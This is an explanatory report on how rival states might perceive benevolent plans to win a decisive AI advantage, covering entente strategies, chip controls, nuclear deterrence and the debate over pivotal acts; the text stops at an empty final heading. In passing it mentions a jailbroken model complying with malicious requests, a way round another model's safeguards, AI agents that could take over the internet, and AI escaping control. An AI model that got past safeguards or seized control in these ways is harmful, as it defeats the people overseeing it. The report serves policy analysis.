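# How rivals perceive benevolent plans to secure a decisive AI advantage

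## What is a decisive AI advantage, and what would it leave to everyone else?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the book's requirement that the holder's advantages be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Some people now argue that artificial intelligence could give one actor such an advantage, and that a well-meaning actor should therefore get it first and use it for everyone's good. Other states would have to decide how to judge that promise.

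The plans come in three kinds. Under a democratic lead, a coalition of democracies secures an advantage in AI and offers other states a share of the benefits on its terms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in 2024 as an "entente strategy". A pivotal act is a single action, taken with a powerful AI system, that permanently removes the danger of anyone building a catastrophic AI. In a national race, one government tries to build the strongest systems before any rival does. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged this in 2024, calling for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

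### A lead, superiority and lock-in

Arguments about AI competition often slide between a lead, military superiority and lock-in. A rival has reason to fear these to very different degrees.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead over China in the most capable models at two to three months, where observers had once assumed a year or more. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"), an October 2026 account of a *Foreign Policy* article, cites the research group Epoch AI for a gap of a few months. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* ("Who is AI's next superpower?") compares performance instead, citing Stanford's AI Index: in March 2026 the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent. None of these figures measures one country's power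 over another, since a country three months behind still has its army, its economy and its own models.

Military superiority is the ability to win, or at least to do far more harm than one suffers. It can be very large and still fall short of domination. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has little leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger. The Taliban outlasted the United States without nuclear weapons. Mateusz imagines an America that could win a war against all the BRICS countries together, though with sizable losses, and considers even that advantage less than decisive.

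The plans' wording blurs this line. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to popularise the race, writes of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as other names for Bostrom's idea. That seems right for Aschenbrenner, but Amodei's phrase, taken alone, could describe a much smaller advantage.

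Lock-in is a distribution of power or values that can no longer be reversed. The United States had an enormous military advantage as the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but this did not lead to lock-in, because the Soviet Union then tested its own bomb. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how long domination must last, but some later ones do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a definition under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, adds that domination is probably a higher bar than the ability to destroy, because the holder may also need to be safe from every future attack. For a rival, it matters a great deal whether the advantage is temporary or permanent. A rival that expects to catch up needs assurances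 only until then, as Patell and Guest observe.

### How a lead could become decisive

The usual argument is that a laboratory uses its best AI system for engineering and experiments to build a better system, which then does the next round of research faster. The gains may spread from software to chip design and then to chip manufacturing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this loop, which the field calls an intelligence explosion, and think its early stages are arguably visible in the work that coding agents already do for AI developers.

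Such a loop would increase the capability lead that a gap of a few months produces. If some measure of capability doubles every *T* months and a follower runs *L* months behind on the same curve, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a gap of three months, that factor is about 1.2 if capability doubles every year, 8 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week. This arithmetic is behind Aschenbrenner's claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months might separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might dominate an opponent who has today's systems but fail to dominate one whose systems are only slightly behind. They also point out that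 the curve assumes each improvement does not make the next one harder to find. Nobody yet knows whether that assumption holds.

Whoever leads in AI capability still has to turn that lead into power over other people. One way is through faster technological development. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive very rapid progress in every kind of technology, which would include weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the resulting military advantage only with that of nuclear weapons.

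More specifically, a sufficiently capable system might use cyberattacks to break into the networks that carry a rival's launch orders, blind its early-warning systems or stop commands from reaching its forces. Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that such attacks are where AI could most plausibly make a difference. Even a temporary disruption might give the attacker time to find the submarines and missile trucks that would otherwise retaliate.

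The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) forecasts that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then quickly build what it needs for a disarming nuclear strike, while states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. Rendall and colleagues list the capabilities that worry other analysts: finding an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, building a missile shield that stops every missile, and developing new biological weapons.

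### Why it might not

Some writers doubt that a lead in AI would last. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to be close behind if American ones reach superintelligence, and recalls that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it a mistake to assume that being faster for a time means staying ahead permanently. Advocates of a durable lead rely partly on American and allied export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, chiefly to China, but The Cipher Brief points out that the gap shrank while these controls were in force.

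The dispute predates current models. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to the objection that progress is continuous, that many projects share it through trade and theft, and that coalitions form against the leader. Kokotajlo later added a note saying his argument contained a big mistake. That does not prove the objection, but it shows how hard the objection has been to answer without assuming a sudden jump.

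Slow adoption further improves the follower's position. If a follower stays three months behind, the leader has three months to turn its models into working weapons, test them, train people to use them and act before the follower reaches the level that made the leader dangerous. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that procurement and production rarely move that fast, and Winter-Levy makes the same point about military doctrine and bureaucracies. He thinks these delays would persist even after an overnight technical breakthrough.

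The strongest objection comes from nuclear deterrence, which rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, describes three ways to take that ability away: destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the networks that command it, or intercept the missiles fired in return. Each looks very hard, and an attacker cannot rehearse any of them against the real target. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of water that is almost opaque to radar, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. Missile trucks can shelter under netting or drive among decoys, neither of which requires advanced technology. Interceptors have less than half an hour to work, and decoys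 cost less than interceptors. American officials are discussing some $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even destroying a government may not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders for that case.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He expects neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, so he argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

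The sceptics' case is stronger on submarines and missile defence, where physics and cost both help the state that wants to keep its deterrent. Their case is weaker on speed, as they admit. For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, that state is vulnerable for a time. A missile shield is visible from space for years before it works, but a sudden improvement in how one side analyses the satellite images it already collects might give no warning. There is also disagreement about how many missiles an attacker would need to destroy to gain an advantage. If 295 of an enemy's 300 missiles could be destroyed, some American planners would see a meaningful gain in facing five weapons instead of 300, while most academic theorists think the remaining five would be enough to deter.

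All of this protects only states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on their behalf. Most countries have neither, so an AI advantage could be decisive against them long before anyone worked out how to find submarines.

### The position of the rival

Russia is far behind in wealth and conventional arms, but it can still refuse a rival's demands, for instance to open its data centres to inspection or change its form of government. It can also deter attacks, and it can reverse a rival's lead by catching up, joining with others against the leader, or waiting for the leader to weaken. A country a few months behind in AI can do all of this too. If one of the plans succeeded and gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, other countries could refuse demands or defend themselves only if the holder allowed it. Lock-in would also prevent them from ever reversing the advantage.

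In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling," the holder uses its advantage to undermine another country's survival. A benevolent plan is at least a promise not to trample. The commitment problem is whether anyone can believe that promise once nobody could enforce it, and it recurs throughout the rest of the argument.

Rivals can also react before the plan succeeds. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still its best bet after other countries react. The last claim depends on what those countries believe, which may differ considerably from what is technically true. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United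 States is close to it, or that Washington would use it for trampling, and Patell and Guest think each of these doubts makes reassurance easier. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller concludes that even though a disarming strike may be technically infeasible, fear of one could still provoke an attack.

Such fear can create a security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A country that fears for its deterrent might disperse its launchers and build more warheads, which leads its neighbour to build more too. Fear can also lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, even though no attack on it is imminent. A government might bomb a rival's data centres this year because it expects to be helpless in five years. Rivals may be unable to infer a state's intentions (what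 it means to do) from its capabilities (what it could do). The same missile shield can protect a population from attack or protect a government from retaliation after it attacks first. Intentions also change faster than arsenals. As Patell and Guest note, officials come and go, and power may alter the aims of the people who hold it, so a rival who is convinced of a state's goodwill today still has reason to watch its capabilities.

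## What does a lead held by democracies offer the states it is meant to outpace?

The entente strategy includes the most explicit offer to the states it would overtake of any plan for a benevolent AI lead. Amodei presents the strategy as his "current guess" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He takes the name from a paper that RAND, an American research institute, was about to publish. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies.

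Amodei expects powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost regardless of who builds it. He sees no comparable reason for it to favour democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The second aim concerns how rivals treat their own people, and it is set before any bargaining with them begins.

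### The bargain

The coalition begins by securing its supply chain and scaling quickly, by training ever larger models on more compute. Meanwhile, it blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei wants this to give the coalition a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one.

In Amodei's plan, the coalition then uses its lead to build "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to spread democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits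 and avoid fighting a superior foe.

At that last step, a rival accepts if *B* − *C* is greater than *W*, where *B* is what it gains from sharing in the benefits, *C* is what it loses by giving up competing, and *W* is what it expects if it refuses and faces the coalition alone. The offer of shared benefits raises *B*, while chip controls, isolation and military superiority all lower *W*. The coalition could therefore win acceptance with generous benefits, or with meagre ones if refusing looked bad enough, so acceptance would not show that the terms were good. Once the rival has stopped competing, *W* falls further, and the coalition could then cut *B* without giving the rival a reason to walk away, which is the commitment problem again.

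It is also unclear what belongs in *B*. Earlier in the essay, Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for poor countries, and he guesses that perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years. He doesn't reconcile this with using the benefits as an incentive. A government that declined to support democracy promotion might wonder whether it would still get the malaria vaccine. The essay gives some reason to think it would, since Amodei thinks it wrong to coerce people who opt out of AI's benefits and wants to respect self-determination when governments are wary of AI economic advisers. But he makes those remarks about development policy and doesn't extend them to adversaries.

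### "Eternal 1991"

Amodei writes that if the strategy works, democracies may be able to turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage, with an "eternal 1991" as the optimistic result. The phrase alludes to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's argument, made around the end of the Cold War, that liberal democracy had finally triumphed. Amodei concedes that this triumph hasn't happened yet and that American officials were wrong to expect trade to liberalise China.

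A coalition that wants a temporary advantage asks its rivals for patience, whereas one that hopes for an "eternal 1991" asks them to accept their position for good. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without being conquered. Seen from Washington, that could stand for a peaceful victory, but for a government whose chief aim is to stay in power, it means that the other superpower ceased to exist.

Amodei's expectations for authoritarian countries make this reading hard to dismiss. He wants democracies to use their superior AI to "win the information war", partly by providing information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He suggests that a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia, could help dissidents across the world if everyone had it in their pocket. He thinks the coalition probably doesn't need to spread its own propaganda,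 because free information undermines repressive governments anyway.

The bargain offers different things to a rival state's population and its rulers. The population might get medicine, growth and political freedom. The rulers would get the medicine and growth too, along with a tool designed to help their citizens remove them from power. The rulers decide whether to accept, and nothing in the terms lets them keep power if they do, even if the outcome would be very good, as Amodei plainly thinks.

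Aschenbrenner had proposed different terms four months earlier, in *Situational Awareness*. The United States would wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful uses of superintelligence and a guarantee of non-interference in their internal affairs. In return, they would accept limits on building such systems themselves. This is a much better deal for a ruling party than Amodei's, but the party could find out whether Washington would keep its promise only after losing the means to respond if Washington broke it.

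### From a bargain to a lead

Later texts offer rival states less. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize power. It puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He argues that today's autocracies depend on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse to be cruel, and that AI could remove that limit. He stresses that he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

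He lists five defences: refusing to sell the party chips, chipmaking tools or data centres; arming democracies with AI; limiting what democratic governments may do with it at home; building an international taboo against its worst abuses; and watching the AI companies, including his own. None of them offers an autocracy anything for complying. He says a coalition that achieved "predominance" could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and its intelligence services could "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A balance of power would not satisfy him, because each bloc could still repress its own population. He also raises a stronger version of his position, that autocracy may no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

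In this essay the lead is also meant to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Amodei thinks it impossible to persuade authoritarian states to stop, but if democracies deny them chips for a few years, the democracies gain a buffer they can "spend" on that caution. He doubts that chip denial can work for longer, because China will eventually make its own chips. That limit would probably not reassure a rival, since Amodei expects the critical period to fall within those same years. He also warns that AI's acceleration of its own development could make the leader very difficult to catch, in which case a few years' delay might leave a rival permanently behind.

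In *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper about two possible futures, Anthropic estimated that American AI systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to foreign data centres, tightening limits on chipmaking equipment and preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the scenario it hopes for, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If capability doubled every six months, the leader would be 1.4 times as capable as a follower three months behind, 4 times as capable as one 12 months behind, and 16 times as capable as one 24 months behind.

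The paper gives three main reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. First, the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and better systems would make repression cheaper and easier to export. Second, the army that fields a new capability first gains from it, and Anthropic thinks this could take weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Third, a neck-and-neck race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety tests. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests,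 against 8 per cent for American reference models.

Anthropic writes that it does not seek to undermine "the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people" and that its concern is with authoritarian systems. But its proposals are hard to limit to those systems. Limits on chips affect Chinese hospitals and universities as well as the security services. In the scenario the paper favours, Chinese AI companies compete for hardly any customers outside a few autocracies. Anthropic also restricts its own customers by ownership. Testifying to the US Senate for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) explained that it refuses service in China and to any company worldwide that is majority-controlled by owners based in China or another restricted region.

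The remaining offer to Beijing is dialogue. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and believes their prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage. It describes the lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and as leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Its evidence is mostly about how a close race pressures companies and governments to neglect safety. This gives the leader a reason to want a gap, but it is little help in predicting whether the trailing country would cooperate, or would hide its work and try harder to catch up.

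The lead itself also looked doubtful within weeks. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July Anthropic was urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly. In *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, Zimmermann (2026) described a new Chinese model from Moonshot AI that competed with the best American ones.

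### Who judges?

Amodei doesn't define what giving up competition would require of China if its government accepted the offer. China might have to stop training large models, admit inspectors, abandon its claims on Taiwan or hold elections. He also doesn't name anyone who would certify that China had complied, or provide for an appeal if the coalition said it had not. The coalition would write the terms, judge whether others met them, and control both the rewards and the penalties.

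Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026. By that Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the US Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic took the model offline. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the order covered the company's two newest models and cited undefined security concerns. It made no exception for allies. The concern was apparently a way round the model's safeguards, and Washington lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened them, so the order was hardly meant to harm foreigners. Still, a state thinking of giving up its own AI for a share of the coalition's could see that a single US department was able to withdraw that share in an afternoon.

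The constraints that Amodei proposes for democracies mostly protect their own citizens. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as absolute limits. He also wants a wider taboo, under which large-scale AI surveillance, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons would count as crimes against humanity. A rival could appeal to that standard, but nobody could enforce it against a coalition with military predominance. Amodei observes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, and he ranks democratic governments as the most serious danger after the Chinese Communist Party.

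A Chinese official could also apply Amodei's warnings to China. Amodei compares a country without powerful AI, facing one that has it, to mice at war with humans. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would survive, partly because AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, and he calls the stakes too high for democracies to rely on it. He uses this reasoning to explain why China must not lead, but it applies just as well to China's position if the strategy succeeds.

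### Tegmark, Ding and the replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West pursues an entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose massively if either wins. He thinks humanity is closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother instead of an eternal 1991.

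His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and permit general systems only when developers could quantitatively guarantee their safety. The United States and China would then harmonise their rules and together coerce everyone else into following them. This is a far better offer for Beijing than the entente, since it makes China one of the two enforcers. Other countries would again live under terms set by others.

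Amodei's *Adolescence* in effect replies that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that authoritarian countries would keep going if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, and that nobody has a way to enforce a halt. A lead at least allows time for caution. As one reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out, the two men disagree about whether losing control of AI is likelier and worse than permanent authoritarian rule. If Tegmark is right about control, it hardly matters who leads, and any promise to share the benefits is worthless because no human government will be able to keep it. If Amodei is right, it matters enormously who leads and what they have promised. Tegmark's prediction that China would respond by racing doesn't depend on how hard control turns out to be.

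Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the *2028* paper from the opposite direction in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks Anthropic exaggerates how fast AI will change the balance of power. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the company expects it by 2028. Ding's study of more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electrification took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

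He also rejects the idea that the only alternative to a democratic lead is worldwide authoritarianism. He notes that the internet didn't democratise China, Russia or Iran, and that Chinese AI need not make other countries authoritarian. The American and Chinese technology industries are also entangled. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model. He isn't convinced that a large American lead makes anyone safer, and he argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants, especially if future agreements rely on verification features built into the chips.

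Anthropic's paper anticipates part of this. It treats compute as self-reinforcing, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods, and AI increasingly does the research itself. A reader of Ding's newsletter complained more bluntly that he gives too little weight to the possibility of very rapid improvement. Ding does consider that possibility, but he replies with OpenAI's account of a small team that had AI write all the code for its software and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after it. Neither side can yet show how fast AI will improve, but the answer matters less to a rival than one might expect. If Ding is right, Beijing has little to fear from a lead of a year or two, but it has to plan for the chance that he is wrong, and it can read in Anthropic's paper how much the company expects that lead to achieve.

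Other critics start from how China would react. *Current Affairs*, an American magazine quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objected that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies strong enough to deter aggression. But he asks what China would do if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The bargain assumes that an isolated rival will eventually come to terms, but doesn't account for what the rival might do before then, while it still has choices.

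### The September 2026 essay

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". That is a change from January, when he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, and from May, when his company said a large lead would make engagement easier.

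The terms for China hardly changed. Amodei still asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". KPBS and NDTV report no new concession in return, such as chips, a share of the benefits or a limit on the American lead. China's foreign ministry responded within two days by complaining about fearmongering.

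China would gain something from a slowdown. It runs the same risk as everyone else from AI that escapes control, and slower progress at the American frontier would give it more time to adapt its defences. But a pact that slows both countries equally would preserve the existing gap, and chip controls would then widen it. China would give up its chance to catch up, which is its main protection against a permanent American lead.

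The essay does alter Beijing's bargaining position. Under the entente, a Chinese refusal would mainly have hurt China, leaving it isolated while the coalition went ahead. A global slowdown fails if China refuses to join, so a refusal would now hurt the democracies too. China has other leverage. NDTV notes that Washington has to restrain China's AI without provoking new limits on the rare earths that American missiles and drones depend on, and that American data centres need Chinese components.

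## What would a pivotal act mean for those who did not choose it?

A pivotal act, unlike a global slowdown, would go ahead whether or not China or anyone else agreed to it. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want.

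Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that Yudkowsky helped to create, defines the term more broadly than this report has so far, as any action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict, to stop researchers stretching the term to cover whatever they already wanted to study. Curing cancer doesn't count, because it would not change the danger from AI. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, black for catastrophe and red for a good outcome. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would not.

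Some proposed pivotal acts involve no attack on anyone. An AI system might copy fifty human researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each could do almost two centuries of alignment work in a week. Most of the controversy is about another proposal, which is to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Pivotal acts are meant to be so large in scale that Arbital counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

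The definition doesn't specify who acts, who agreed to the act, or whose idea of a good outcome applies. Even the fifty researchers would probably alarm a foreign government, since the laboratory running them could have them work on weapons instead.

### Why a laboratory would act alone

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes at length. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of one group being able to build an AI that could destroy the world, five more would be able to. If each of those five independently had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. With ten groups it would be 35 per cent. Even the most careful laboratory therefore can't protect anyone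 just by being careful. Restraint by the largest companies would only delay the danger, because chips and methods would keep improving until smaller groups could build such an AI too.

He also thought persuasion would come too late. If a laboratory used its AI to improve public debate, he expected a careless competitor to build the dangerous system six months later anyway. Anything able to stop every competitor would be too powerful to be "passively safe", meaning harmless because it is weak. The laboratory would therefore have to align and then use a system that could kill everyone.

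His stand-in example was destroying the world's AI chips. He said he did not advocate this and chose it because it slightly overestimated the power required. He also wanted to be frank that any adequate act would be frightening.

### What the intention does by itself

Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticised this kind of reasoning in an earlier post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first successful laboratory to shut down all the others by force. He agreed with them that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build it if the world let them, but he disagreed that the laboratory should therefore shut down the others. He argued that such a plan does harm as soon as a laboratory adopts it, long before the laboratory has an AI that could carry it out.

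The laboratory would need staff who tolerate a hostile stance towards everyone else, so other institutions would stop wanting to work with it. Because staff change jobs, competitors would eventually hear of the plan. They would fear for their property and physical safety, which would give them a reason to gain the advantage first and take more risks to do so. Inside the laboratory, trust would become harder as the team grew, and new recruits who voiced doubts would look like potential defectors. Critch later added that a chief executive who hires people willing to break laws and cross borders for the greater good has to wonder whether they will one day use an AGI against him. If the laboratory did obtain the power, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, at a time when it should be checking its work.

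Critch was writing mainly about companies. A company that feels threatened can speed up its own work or complain to its government, but a nuclear-armed state can threaten the country where the laboratory is based. The state may also be unable to tell whether the laboratory is acting alone or for that country's government.

One commenter on the post doubted that these intentions make racing much worse, because AI developers already have many reasons to race. That is plausible for companies competing for customers, but less so for a government that regards AI as one important technology among several. The prospect of a winner who disables everyone else's AI would give that government a new reason to hurry.

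John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the harms of acting alone without comparing them with the odds of getting governments to act together. He argued that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though everyone understands plagues and there is little money in the work. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act would raise the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. A hundredfold advantage is possible only if the joint route has at most a 1 per cent chance of success, since no probability can exceed one. Wentworth gave no calculation to support so low a figure. He later wrote that he should lose some credit for the prediction, because over the following year the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, though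 he still didn't expect a ban.

Another commenter asked what the laboratory would do the day after destroying the chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would start to rebuild. To prevent that, the commenter argued, the laboratory would need to be able to defeat every army and then either govern the world or persuade existing governments to obey it. Wentworth agreed that the act would also have to stop new chips from appearing, but suggested that AI-driven propaganda might achieve this without provoking governments. The commenter replied that this was still an AI-powered world government. For a rival, this is the most important exchange in the debate, because an act that removed a danger permanently would need permanent enforcement, and so would amount to lock-in even if the people responsible had no wish to rule.

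### A process with many participants

Critch thinks a laboratory does not have to do everything itself, because before it builds AGI it will probably develop other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He supports having some way to shut down an out-of-control AI, but he does not want AI companies to build the means of doing so.

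In his second post, Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome, the safer world itself, from a pivotal act, in which a single actor brings it about, and a pivotal process, in which many actors do. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any infrastructure that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch considers the process safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would cause alarm by planning to change everything alone. He concedes that it involves very hard coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

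Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the "world global dictatorship" that controlled the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. Another commenter, an engineer, asked what would happen if the system, based in the United States, detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A false alarm could then lead to an attack on another country.

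If China ran the devices on its own territory, Chinese officials would decide whether to use them. Critch's process is safer for rivals to the extent that it gives them this kind of veto. A network of ten allied democracies that excluded China would look to Beijing much like one of them acting alone. Each veto also makes the outcome less certain, because a participant that can refuse to use the devices can let a careless developer carry on, which is the danger Yudkowsky started from.

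### Would secrecy help?

Staff turnover makes it difficult for a laboratory to avoid Critch's problems by keeping its plan secret. The general argument is also already public, and any intelligence service can read it. A rival learns nothing from a denial if a laboratory with a secret plan would deny it as readily as a laboratory without one. Secrecy therefore leads rivals to suspect even laboratories that have no such plan. In 2022 Critch thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the pivotal act philosophy, but a foreign government would have had no obvious way to confirm this.

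Secrecy also removes outside criticism. One of Critch's readers said MIRI might have a workable plan that was too dangerous to publish, but that outsiders also had to consider that MIRI might be deluding itself.

In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob B, a commenter who thinks a pivotal act is probably necessary, worried that making the subject shameful would silence the people who take it seriously, so that somebody would end up rushing into a plan at the last minute. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance of needing such an act should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts. Another commenter answered that if many AI safety researchers advocated pivotal acts, decision-makers would be less willing to trust or work with them.

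Open debate would probably produce better plans, but it would not make them more acceptable to a rival, since a published plan to shut down China's AI projects would mainly help Beijing prepare. Whether the plan is secret or open, the rival would object that someone else would be making the decision.

### Acting without consent

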